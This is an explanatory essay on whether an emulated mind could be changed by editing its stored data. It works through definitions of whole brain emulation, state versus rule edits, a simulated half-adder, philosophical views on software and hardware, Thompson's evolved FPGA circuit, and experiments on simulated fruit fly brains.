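# Can an emulated mind be modified by editing its representation rather than its physical substrate?

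## What an emulated mind is and what it means to edit one

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to copy the workings of a particular brain into a computer program. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a list of neurons and their connections, and run a program that calculates, moment by moment, what each neuron does next. If the copy were good enough, it would behave essentially like the original brain. The idea, also called "mind uploading", was mostly confined to science fiction until *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gave it a technical roadmap and definitions that researchers still use.

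"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" distinguishes emulating a brain from emulating a mind. A brain emulator is software that models the states and dynamics of a brain at a fairly fine level of detail. A mind emulation is a brain emulator accurate enough to produce the experiences that go with having a mind, and a person emulation reproduces one particular mind. A brain emulator might therefore not produce a mind, and people who agree on all the engineering can still disagree about whether it does.

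Sandberg and Bostrom also hypothesize that people could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. They would need a database of its low-level parts, plus the local rules by which those parts change from one moment to the next. An editor would rewrite that database.

### Emulation, simulation and duplication

The difference between simulating and emulating a brain has a simple mathematical form. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, including such things as the voltage of every neuron. A rule f takes that state together with the incoming signals I and gives the next state. A further rule g turns the state into outputs O, such as movements:

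x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))  and  O(t) = g(x(t))

A program simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its states also change by the same rule as the brain's, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Real brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would track the original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore loosen the definition, suggesting that a model could count as an emulation if its errors stayed smaller than the brain's own noise.

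*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The report adds that an emulation matches the brain's internal causes only at some chosen level of biological detail, and nobody yet knows which level is enough.

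A simulation can have as many neurons as a human brain without being an emulation. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with about 86 billion neurons, matching the human brain. But according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the connections it should have.

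Duplicating a brain is different, because a duplicate has to work by the same physical processes as the original. Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, explains this with a standard model of a forest fire. The model is a grid of cells, each holding 0 for bare ground, 1 for a tree or 2 for a burning tree, and a tree catches fire when a neighbouring tree burns. A laptop can run the model by storing each cell as a pattern of electric charge, without anything burning. The same model describes a board of matches placed close enough together that each one lights the next, but the board duplicates the fire because heat spreads real flames from match to match.

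By that standard, an emulation on an ordinary computer duplicates nothing biological. Brinz would call it a simulation, since it shares a mathematical structure with the brain but none of the brain's electrochemistry. (Sandberg and Bostrom reserve "emulation" for the most faithful programs, while Brinz distinguishes all such programs from physical copies.) Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, similarly contrasts uploading with a teleporter that rebuilds a person molecule by molecule. The teleporter preserves the person's physical organisation, while uploading preserves only the functional organisation, in a different material. Editing a molecular duplicate would therefore require something like brain surgery, whereas an editor can change an emulation by changing its data.

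### The layers of an emulation

A running emulation has several layers, and "editing the mind" can mean something different at each. The hardware is the physical substrate. The simulator is the program that computes the next state. The representation is the data the simulator reads, made up of lasting stored parameters and the momentary current state. The top layer is the mind that some people expect the emulation to produce. The table shows what one synapse, a junction where one neuron passes signals to another, corresponds to at each layer.

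| Layer | What it consists of | The synapse in that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips and memory | A few dozen tiny electric charges |
| Simulator | The program that computes each next state | Code for how a synapse of this type passes on a signal |
| Stored parameters | Lasting properties and connections of the parts | Which neuron sends, which receives, and how strong the link is |
| Current state | Values that hold at this moment | How far recent use has temporarily weakened or boosted the link |
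| Mind | Thoughts, memories and experiences, if there are any | Perhaps a very small share in a memory or a skill |

The "few dozen charges" come from a storage estimate. For a model that tracks the firing of individual neurons, Sandberg and Bostrom allow eight bytes per connection, half to record what connects to what and half for the synapse's state. Eight bytes are 64 bits, and ordinary working memory stores each bit as a charged or empty capacitor. A human brain has about 10^15 connections, so storing them all takes some 8,000 terabytes. If the chemistry inside neurons turns out to matter, a model may need dozens more entries per synapse.

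In a living brain, the strength of a synapse changes with experience, and a faithful emulation has to reproduce this. Its simulator would apply a learning rule and write each synapse's new strength back into the stored data. The rule might, for instance, strengthen a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaken it when the order is reversed. So the representation changes as the emulation runs, even if no outsider edits it. Sandberg and Bostrom think that an emulation without any synaptic change would probably be a severely confused mind, unable to form new long-term memories.

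Engineers could directly inspect the hardware, the program and the data, but not the mind. No entry in the database would be labelled "fear of dogs" or "first day at school". If such fears and memories are there at all, they are spread across very many parts and their interactions.

### State edits and rule edits

An edit to the representation is either a state edit, which changes a current value such as a neuron's voltage, or a rule edit, which changes how a part behaves or what it connects to.

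A household budget in a spreadsheet shows the difference between a state edit and a rule edit. Entering a new bank balance is a state edit, which changes the totals but not how the sheet calculates them. Rewriting the interest formula is a rule edit, which changes how the sheet calculates interest on every balance from then on. Neither edit changes the spreadsheet program, just as editing an emulated brain's data doesn't change the simulator.

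In the notation above, a state edit replaces x(t) with another state and continues from there using the same f, while a rule edit changes f. For the synapse in the table, a state edit might clear the temporary fatigue built up over the last few hundred milliseconds. A rule edit might double the synapse's strength or attach it to a different neuron.

Synaptic strength is a borderline case. It is a stored number that changes as the program runs in an emulation that learns, so a mathematician could fairly count it as part of x(t). But it also determines how the synapse responds to every later signal, so rewriting it belongs with the rule edits. The boundary depends partly on timescale, since short-term fatigue fades by itself, while a changed strength stays until further learning or another edit alters it.

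State edits can be harmful even though they are momentary. Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed, so a very small disturbance can sometimes grow into a difference in behaviour. A state edit can also leave a permanent trace indirectly. If an editor makes two neurons fire in close succession, the learning rule may strengthen the synapse between them, changing a parameter that the editor did not change directly.

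### Why an emulation looks easier to edit than a brain

Just to read the wiring of a biological brain, researchers fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, image the sections and trace each neuron through the images. Recording a living brain avoids destroying it but misses most of the detail. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, who describe these methods, none had yet captured the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once.

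An emulation would already have every modelled value in memory, so a program could look up any synapse and change it without altering its neighbours. It could also copy the whole file first, run the edited and unedited versions side by side on the same inputs, and go back to the original if the result was bad. Surgeons cannot try an operation on a spare copy of the patient or put tissue back exactly as it was. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the software around an emulation to keep backups routinely, and they mention simulated drugs and simulated brain stimulation as ways to introduce signals directly. Asimov Press counts this ease of manipulation among the main attractions of emulating brains.

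All of this makes an edit easy to carry out, but it doesn't make the right edit easy to choose. Emulation seems feasible because of the hypothesis that engineers can build an emulation without understanding how its parts add up to a memory or a mood. If so, they can also have a perfect database and not know which of its 10^15 connections to change. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that someone could know every component of a brain and still have no insight into how the components produce intelligence or consciousness.

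The level of detail also limits what an editor can change. If a model of firing neurons has no variable for a particular hormone, the editor can't adjust that hormone's level, and a simulated drug can act only on chemistry that the model includes. Most of the experts Sandberg and Bostrom polled at their 2007 workshop thought that an emulation would need something between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the concentrations of chemicals inside them. The model with chemical concentrations would allow a much wider range of edits.

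### Four questions in one

Asking whether someone can modify an emulated mind by editing its representation, rather than its substrate, runs together four questions that need separate answers.

An emulated mind's data are stored as charges in a computer's memory, so editing the data also changes the machine physically. The question's wording is misleading if it suggests that an editor could alter the data and leave the machine unchanged.

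Editing an emulation changes a mind only if the emulation has one. Functionalists, who hold that mental states depend on causal organisation and not on material, think it could; others hold that consciousness is essentially biological. Chalmers notes that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, although a simulated computer is a computer, and much of the dispute is over which of these a simulated brain resembles. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, whose median estimate was a 90 per cent chance that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. The group rated brain simulations the most likely kind of system to support subjective experience. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already take digital minds seriously, so the estimate is weak evidence about who is right.

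Whether an edit counts as an emulated mind modifying itself depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A technician who rewrites an emulation's synapses overnight is doing something close to surgery. The case is less clear when the emulated person requests the edit or types it in, or when the learning rule makes the change during normal running.

Even someone who is sure that an emulation is conscious may not know whether the same person remains. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin who would have the same conscious states as him but would still be somebody else. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise list "mind emulation" and "personal identity emulation" as separate levels of success, and examine neither. Edits raise the same question, though they may seem less drastic than an upload because the same program keeps running. The backups that make editing convenient also allow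 the edited and unedited versions to exist at once.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. The largest piece of human brain tissue that Zanichelli and colleagues could report at single-synapse resolution was about a cubic millimetre. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project that is just starting to collect five years of brain scans. The answer therefore rests mostly on philosophical argument and on small models, such as simulated circuits and fly brains.

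## How a simulated logic circuit is rewired by changing data

A half-adder is one of the smallest circuits that do arithmetic. It adds two binary digits, A and B, by feeding both to two logic gates. The XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, which gives the sum digit. The AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which gives the carry. For 1+1, the carry is 1 and the sum digit is 0, so the result is 10, which is binary for two.

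A program can simulate this circuit by storing each gate as four bits, which are its outputs for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, in that order. XOR is stored as 0110 and AND as 0001. To find a gate's output for inputs A and B, the simulator computes 2A + B and returns the bit that many places after the first. When both inputs are 1, 2A + B is 3, so the simulator returns the last bit, which is 0 for XOR and 1 for AND.

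Changing the last bit of the XOR table from 0 to 1 makes the table 0111, which describes an OR gate. The circuit then gets one of its four possible sums wrong.

| Sum | Carry (AND, 0001) | Sum digit before (XOR, 0110) | Answer before | Sum digit after (OR, 0111) | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0+0 | 0 | 0 | 00 (zero) | 0 | 00 (zero) |
| 0+1 | 0 | 1 | 01 (one) | 1 | 01 (one) |
| 1+0 | 0 | 1 | 01 (one) | 1 | 01 (one) |
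| 1+1 | 1 | 0 | 10 (two) | 1 | 11 (three) |

This is a rule edit. A state edit would instead overwrite the sum digit, and the simulator would replace the editor's digit with the answer from the table the next time it updated the gate.

The connections are also data, stored in a list that records A and B as the inputs to both gates. If an editor changes one entry so that the AND gate takes A twice, the carry is 1 whenever A is 1, and 1+0 comes out as three even with the original XOR table.

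How far an edit spreads depends on how the programmer organised the data. A larger circuit that adds two-digit binary numbers contains several XOR gates. If each gate has its own table and the editor changes only the table for the lowest digit's gate, 3+1 comes out as 5. If all the XOR gates share one table, the same one-bit change turns them all into OR gates, and 3+1 comes out as 7. Someone editing an emulated brain would face a similar choice between changing one synapse and changing a setting shared by every synapse of its type.

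### What changes in the machine

These edits work through ordinary physical causes at every step, even though they move no physical gates. Changing the last bit of the XOR table from 0 to 1 puts charge on a capacitor in the computer's memory. When the simulator later reads that bit, the charge shifts the voltage on a wire, transistors further along switch differently, and the screen eventually shows the wrong answer, 11 instead of 10.

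A machine's wiring is which components connect to which, and its state is the charges and voltages those components have at a given moment. The encyclopedia article *Hardware and Software* illustrates the difference with a light switch, which people turn on and off but whose parts they rarely change. Computers change state constantly, and even loading a program alters the machine electrically, as the website Counterbalance points out.

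Editing the representation and modifying the substrate are both physical changes. Editing the representation changes the computer's state, while modifying the substrate usually means changing the computer's wiring or materials. Attaching a synapse to a different neuron would change the wiring of a living brain, but in an emulation it changes the computer's state by storing a different number at some address in memory.

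Abbott (2019), in *The Bit (and Three Other Abstractions) Define the Borderline*, argues that the truth table is nothing over and above the charges, using a light switch as an example. People build the switch so that flipping it changes the world in a way they understand as the light being on. "On" is an abstraction, so strictly the switch doesn't turn the light "on". In the same way, engineers build computers to perform physical operations that people understand as manipulating symbols. On that view, "0111" is a description of four charges, and an editor has no separate object to change.

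### Stored programs and universal machines

Computers did not always allow this kind of editing. In the early days, people often changed a computer's program by rewiring the machine or resetting its switches, as Rapaport explains in *Philosophy of Computer Science*. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel compared this fixed programming to an automatic dishwasher, which washes, rinses and dries in an order built into its wiring.

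In 1936, Alan Turing had already described a machine that would not need rewiring. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. For each combination of internal state and current symbol, a fixed table of instructions determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Most Turing machines do a single job, such as adding two numbers. A universal Turing machine has a more general job, which is to find the next instruction on the tape, carry it out and repeat. If someone writes another machine's table and data on the tape, the universal machine will do whatever that machine would have done. Rapaport likens the single-purpose machine to a music box with one tune and the universal machine to a player piano, which can play anything punched into its paper roll.

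A stored-program computer does the same with electronic memory instead of the tape. Since its instructions and data are stored in the same memory, a running program can overwrite instructions as easily as data. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum therefore called a program "a transformation of one computer into another". However, Rapaport notes that a universal machine can change the program on its tape but not its own cycle of finding and carrying out instructions. Likewise, no change to the half-adder's truth tables will alter the simulator's calculation of 2A + B.

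Rapaport also discusses the distinction between behaving in a way that fits a rule and consulting the rule. Planets move according to the laws of physics without consulting them. A single-purpose Turing machine also only fits its table, whereas a universal machine consults the instructions on its tape. A physical XOR gate and a simulated one differ in the same way. The physical gate contains no table. Its transistors are arranged so that its voltages fit the pattern 0110, and turning it into an OR gate means building it differently. The simulator consults a stored table every time it works out the simulated gate's output, so a single edit to the table can change how the gate behaves.

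Neurons presumably resemble the physical gate in that, as far as anyone knows, a neuron doesn't store its response rule and read it before firing. Emulating a brain therefore requires not only copying it into another material but also writing down the rules that describe its tissue's behavior as data for a program to read. An editor can rewrite those rules only because they are stored as data.

### Microcode and reconfigurable chips

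Microcode is one intermediate case between soldered wires and a table in memory. It is a layer of stored instructions, found in many processors, below the ones that programmers normally use. When a program calls for a complicated operation, the processor looks up a sequence of smaller steps in its control memory and carries them out. Manufacturers can correct some faults by releasing new microcode, which the computer loads when it starts. This changes how the operation works without altering the transistors. Any program that relies on the operation, including a simulator, then works differently too.

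The data loaded into a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) determine what circuit the chip forms. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an FPGA with a 64 by 64 grid of small cells, each wired to its four neighbours. Electronic selectors inside each cell determine which incoming signals it uses, what logical function it applies to them and what it passes on in each direction. Bits in the chip's memory control those selectors, and software on an ordinary PC can rewrite the bits. Thompson needed 18 bits per cell for the features he used.

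The table below compares what it would take to turn an XOR gate into an OR gate in each kind of machine.

| Kind of gate or operation | What determines its behaviour | How to turn XOR into OR |
|---|---|---|
| Gate in an ordinary chip | Permanent connections between transistors | Make a different chip |
| Cell in an FPGA | Bits that set the cell's selectors | Rewrite the bits, which sends signals along a different route |
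| Operation built from microcode | Steps in the processor's control memory | Rewrite the steps |
| Simulated gate | Truth table in working memory | Change one bit |

Loading data into an FPGA is hard to classify as a change of state or of wiring. It looks like a change of state because only the contents of a memory change and the metal stays where it is. But signals then take a different physical path, and a particular spot on the chip starts behaving as an OR gate, as if the chip had been rewired. The simulated half-adder has no such spot, because the processor fetches a bit from a table using the same general-purpose circuits it would use for a spreadsheet. This difference doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it could matter for consciousness if integrated information theory (IIT) is right, since IIT identifies consciousness with the cause-effect structure of the physical system itself.

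### Does the line between software and hardware depend on the user?

If the same edit can count as rewiring or as loading data, perhaps the distinction was never very deep. The philosopher James Moor's "Three Myths of Computer Science" (1978) calls it a myth that software and hardware are fundamentally different kinds of thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, Moor starts from the fact that any program can be viewed both as coded instructions and as a physical arrangement that stores them. Every program has some physical form, even if it is only ink on paper, and the earliest programs were patterns of wires and levers. People also draw the line in different places depending on their work. A circuit engineer may treat as software something that an application programmer would call part of the machine.

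Moor therefore defined software relative to a person and a computer. The software is the programs that run on the computer and contain instructions the person can change, and everything else in the system is hardware. Rapaport points out that a Java program is then software for the programmer who wrote it, but hardware for a user who can't read Java or can't get at the file. Likewise, a computer's wiring can be software for a technician who knows how to rewire it.

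Under this definition, whether an emulated mind can be modified by editing data depends partly on who would do the editing. The stored strengths of the synapses would be software for a technician who has permission to change them, but hardware for the emulated person if that person has no such access, much as the synapses of a living brain are hardware for its owner.

Moor's definition is somewhat unsatisfying because it makes a program hardware for someone who forgets the password. The philosopher Peter Suber goes further and counts hardware as software too, because he thinks any physical structure is a pattern that some machine could read and execute. Duncan (2017) tries to restore a clear distinction by asking what each thing is for. On this view, a program is a specification made up of instructions that someone has recorded in a physical object so that a machine can read them. Hardware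 is an artifact whose working brings about the result of a calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Duncan, a program sets the standard for what the machine should do, so a machine that departs from its program is malfunctioning.

If the half-adder's stored XOR table is 0110 and the machine returns 1 for the inputs 1 and 1, the hardware is faulty. If the table is 0111, the same output means the hardware is working correctly, and any mistake is in the table. The difference between a broken machine and a bad table doesn't depend on who has the password, so Duncan seems to have found a distinction that Moor's definition misses.

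The specification and the machine play different roles, but editing the specification is still a physical change. A machine can read a specification only if something physical embodies it, and changing the specification means changing whatever embodies it. Moor and Duncan could agree on every physical event involved in editing an emulated brain. Moor's definition is more useful for asking who has access to the data, and Duncan's for asking whether a fault in an emulation comes from its data or from the machine.

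### Simulated calculators and simulated storms

The simulated half-adder really adds, so the answer it gives after the edit is really wrong. If its output were connected to a shop's till, it could overcharge a customer. Chalmers's simulated rainstorm is different, since nothing gets wet. In *Intermediate States*, the software designer and blogger Wyrd Smythe makes the same point about lasers, which a computer can simulate very precisely without emitting any laser light.

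An adder is defined entirely by how its outputs depend on its inputs, so it can be made of charges, cogs or water valves. A storm requires moving air and falling water as well as the right pattern of dependence. A simulation can reproduce the pattern in either case, but not the air and water that a storm needs.

A further complication is that a pattern can be finer or coarser. Smythe simulates two versions of the full-adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits. One uses five gates of three types and the other uses nine identical NOR gates. They give the same sums by different internal steps. When Smythe changed one input of the nine-gate version from 0 to 1, the circuit took eight ticks of the simulation's clock to settle, and its carry output was wrongly 1 from the fourth tick until the seventh. This doesn't affect the addition, because digital computers wait for circuits to settle before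 using their outputs, so an editor could swap one version for the other and still have the same adder.

It is much less clear whether an emulated brain would keep the same mind after a similar edit to part of it. If only outward behaviour matters, the internal steps are as irrelevant as the brief error in the carry. If minds depend on the internal pattern of causes, a swap that no outside observer could detect might still change the mind. If consciousness resembles laser light, as Smythe suspects, no version of the program would produce it.

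Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort theories of consciousness by which level of description is critical in each theory. Their five levels are behaviour, computation, a system's intrinsic causal structure, the organisation of a living organism, and the organism together with its environment. They treat the claim that consciousness needs a particular material as an extra constraint that can apply at several levels. A simulated calculator matches a real one at the first two levels, which is all that calculating requires. A simulated brain might match a real one at some levels but not others.

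The calculator and storm examples can't settle which levels matter. People classify them correctly because they already know what adding and raining consist of, and nobody has comparable knowledge about minds. Functionalists who compare a mind to a calculator are assuming what they have to show, that the right pattern of dependence is sufficient for a mind. Opponents who compare it to a storm likewise assume their own conclusion, that something physical would be missing.

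Some critics doubt even the calculator example, because someone has to interpret the calculator's voltages as numbers. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, treats simulation as relative to an observer for practical purposes, using the example of a language model simulating a coin toss. In his proposed test, the observer decides which words count as heads and which as tails, then checks whether their causal model of the coin is a correct simplification of what the language model does. So a system can simulate something for one person and not for another. The blog post *Why we'll never be downloaded* (2009) goes further about uploading, arguing that a program represents a particular person only because other people take it to, so it is no more that person than a photograph would be.

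The half-adder shows that there is some truth in this. If an observer reads every high voltage as 0 and every low voltage as 1, the AND gate becomes an OR gate, and the XOR gate becomes one that outputs 1 when its inputs match. The edit that turned XOR into OR now counts as turning that matching gate into an AND gate. What the device computes therefore depends partly on the labels, but the way its voltages affect one another does not. When both inputs are high, the edit changes the sum output from low to high, whether or not anyone is observing it. People who think an emulation could have a mind need to base their argument on this causal structure, because it is hardly plausible that someone's pain could depend on how an engineer chose to label the voltages.

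### An evolved circuit that its logical diagram didn't explain

So far, anyone who knew the stored data could predict exactly what an edit would do, because engineers carefully design circuits to make this possible. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that can take many voltages, but designers ensure that only two ranges count, one for 0 and one for 1. Most digital designs also use a clock to keep the parts in step, and limit how neighbouring parts can affect each other. Abbott regards the resulting bit as a bridge between physical devices and abstract symbols, and as the basis for the distinction between hardware and software.

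Thompson wanted to see what would happen without those restrictions. He used a 10-by-10 corner of the FPGA described above, with 100 cells and 1,800 configuration bits. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, at about 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output steady at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock or outside timing components. Each cell passes a signal on within a few nanoseconds, but the tones repeat about every millisecond and every tenth of a millisecond, so the cells had to measure intervals far longer than their own delays, which many people thought was impossible.

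A program began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, loaded each into the real chip and scored how well the circuit told the tones apart. It then bred 50 new strings from the better ones, with random changes, and repeated this for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100 the best circuit worked without visible error. Earlier generations had produced waveforms that Thompson thought would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The cells were no longer doing logic in the usual sense, because evolution had used whatever the transistors did when connected in odd ways.

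Thompson looked for the cells that mattered by having a program fix the outputs of randomly chosen cells at 0 or 1 and keep each change that did no harm. He checked doubtful cases by eye on an oscilloscope. He could fix all but 32 cells without affecting performance. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, so according to the logic diagram they couldn't affect it. Yet when he fixed the output of one of these cells, which fed into no other cell, the circuit's performance fell severely. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

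In this case, editing the description does not predict what the same edit does to the device. Fixing the output of a disconnected cell can change the circuit's behaviour, though someone working from the diagram would expect no effect. The diagram also omits the circuit's position on the chip. When Thompson loaded the same 1,800 bits into a different region of the same chip, the best circuit's score dropped by about 7 per cent, though every cell had the same function and connections as before.

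*Why we'll never be downloaded* uses this experiment to argue against uploading. It names electrical induction as the cause more definitely than Thompson did, but its main point still holds: whether two systems are "logically equivalent" depends on how much detail the description includes. The post argues that a brain must be like the evolved circuit, so a list of neurons and their states would leave out effects that matter, and a faithful copy would need every molecule. The comparison has some force because brains also evolved without a designer to keep their parts from interfering with one another, so a wiring diagram could easily miss an influence that doesn't travel through a synapse.

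The evidence falls well short of showing that every molecule must be simulated. Thompson's circuit depended on some unexpected physical details but not on many others. He could hold the outputs of 68 of its 100 cells constant without affecting its performance. It worked perfectly across the 10-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, and went slightly wrong only when he warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. After he moved the circuit to a new region of the chip, another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The experiment gives good reason to suspect that a simple description may omit something important, but no way to tell in advance what that will be.

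In this comparison, Thompson's circuit corresponds to the living brain, not to the emulation. A simulation of the circuit on an ordinary computer, built only from its logical diagram, would very probably fail to tell the tones apart. But its response to edits would depend only on its data and the simulator, and holding a disconnected cell at a constant value would have no effect. To make the simulation match the chip, the programmer would have to add variables for the hidden couplings, and an editor could then change those too.

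An incomplete description of a brain would cause the same trouble. With enough computing time, editors could predict the effects of their changes on the emulation, but still be quite wrong about the effects of the corresponding changes on the brain. One way to check for this is to silence a neuron in the model and the matching neuron in the animal, for instance, and compare the effects on behaviour.

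## Editing simulated fly brains: what experiments show

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) changed a simulation of an adult fruit fly's central brain and compared the results with those of matching changes in living flies. Their model has 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Its wiring comes from a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, traced from electron microscope images of a real brain.

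Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule, which modellers call "leaky integrate-and-fire". Incoming signals push a neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires a spike if the voltage reaches a threshold. For neuron i, the rule is:

dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T  and  dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

Here v_i is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting level of −52 millivolts (mV), and g_i is the input acting on it. The constant T, 20 milliseconds, sets how slowly the voltage responds, and τ, 5 milliseconds, sets how quickly the input fades. When v_i reaches −45 mV, the neuron spikes, drops back to −52 mV and cannot spike again for 2.2 milliseconds.

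When another neuron j spikes, g_i jumps by w_ji after 1.8 milliseconds. The program calculates w_ji by multiplying the number of synapses from j to i by 0.275 mV, and makes the result negative if j is inhibitory, meaning that it makes its targets less likely to fire. Shiu and colleagues tuned only the 0.275 mV value themselves. The other constants came from earlier measurements and models.

Overwriting a value of v or g is therefore a state edit, and changing a value of w is a rule edit.

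### One edit worked through

Suppose neuron j connects to neuron i through 100 synapses, which makes w_ji 27.5 mV. The threshold is only 7 mV above the resting level, so one spike from j looks like more than enough to make i fire. But the input fades much faster than the voltage can respond to it. If i starts at rest, the equations give the rise in its voltage t milliseconds after the input arrives:

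rise = (w_ji / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

This peaks after about 9 milliseconds, at 0.157 times w_ji. With 100 synapses the voltage rises by 4.3 mV and neuron i stays silent.

If an editor changed the stored number of synapses from 100 to 200, the voltage would peak at 8.7 mV above rest. This is above the 7 mV threshold, so neuron i would fire about 6 milliseconds after neuron j. The smallest number of synapses that would make i fire is 162. Dividing the 7 mV threshold by 0.275 mV per synapse gives 26, which is too few.

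The edit makes the most difference when j's spikes are isolated. Even with the original 100 synapses, i fires if j spikes twice 10 milliseconds apart, because the second push arrives before the first has leaked away. A state edit that set v_i to −45 mV would make i fire once, but the next isolated spike from j would again have no visible effect.

### Comparing the model with living flies

Most of the tests concerned feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. Shiu and colleagues activated a neuron in the model by feeding it random spikes at a chosen average rate, and silenced one by deleting all its outputs. They then checked whether MN9 fired. In living flies, they used optogenetics, giving chosen neurons light-sensitive channels so that a laser could switch them on or off.

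The table shows some of the changes they made.

| Change in the model | Effect in the model | Living flies |
|---|---|---|
| Activate each of 106 cell types in the feeding region | 11 types make MN9 fire | 10 of the 11 lifted the proboscis, and so did 4 of the other 95 |
| Silence each of six neurons that respond to water | All six weaken MN9's response to water | Silencing five of the six made flies extend the proboscis less often |
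| Silence a neuron called Usnea | No large effect on the response to water | Flies extended the proboscis less often |
| Shuffle the connection strengths at random | Sugar strongly activates MN9 in 1 of 100 shuffled brains, against every run with the real wiring | No equivalent test |

The experiments tested 164 predictions in all, and 91 per cent held. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy. Only 14 of the 106 cell types in the table's first row lifted the proboscis, so guessing that none would do so would have been right for 92 of them. Without that experiment, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent, which is still impressive for a model that treats every neuron as identical apart from its connections.

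Some edits to the model don't have the effect they have in a real fly. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but has no effect on MN9 in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom inhibits a second neuron that normally holds back a third, so that activating Phantom releases the third. The model can't reproduce this because all its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. The model also fails for another neuron, Usnea, which seems to work partly through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model doesn't include. In both cases the model leaves out something that appears to affect the fly's behaviour, just as a diagram of Thompson's evolved circuit would leave out its hidden couplings.

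The size of an edit poorly predicted the size of its effect. When Shiu and colleagues made every synapse in the model 30 per cent stronger or weaker, adjusting the sensory input to compensate, its predictions were still 88 and 85 per cent accurate. Changing the effect of the transmitter glutamate mattered far more for some behaviours. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, but in the original model it always inhibits them, and roughly one neuron in four uses it. When the researchers made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the rate of false alarms among the 106 cell types rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

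### Giving the simulated brain a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. A co-founder called the fly the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

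Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. The company connected the 2024 brain model to an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, runs the brain model, reads a few of its output neurons and moves the body. Two neurons steer, another sets forward speed, and MN9 controls feeding, whereas a real fly has more than a thousand neurons carrying commands from the brain to the body. The team chose by hand how strongly each output affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, work out the leg movements. The fly's visual system is connected, but Eon Systems calls it somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects behaviour.

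This limits what editing the brain data could do. Silencing a steering neuron might stop the virtual fly from turning properly. But no edit to the brain would give it a different way of moving its legs, because the leg movements are stored in the controllers.

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) fills part of this gap. It maps the wiring of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Modellers can now follow signals from the senses to the neurons that drive the muscles.

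Within days, members of the public had connected simulations based on the map to various games and tasks. Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) describes simulated flies that parallel park, solve a Rubik's Cube and dance to "YMCA". The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), found that most of the projects whose code he could locate did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, was overtrained on one song and made little use of what it saw. Other programmers had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or let a learning algorithm adjust the connectome itself, which in Mineault's view made the real wiring "beside the point".

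Mineault also notes that a wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes, or the neurons' electrical properties. Modellers have to guess these, borrow them from other studies or fit them.

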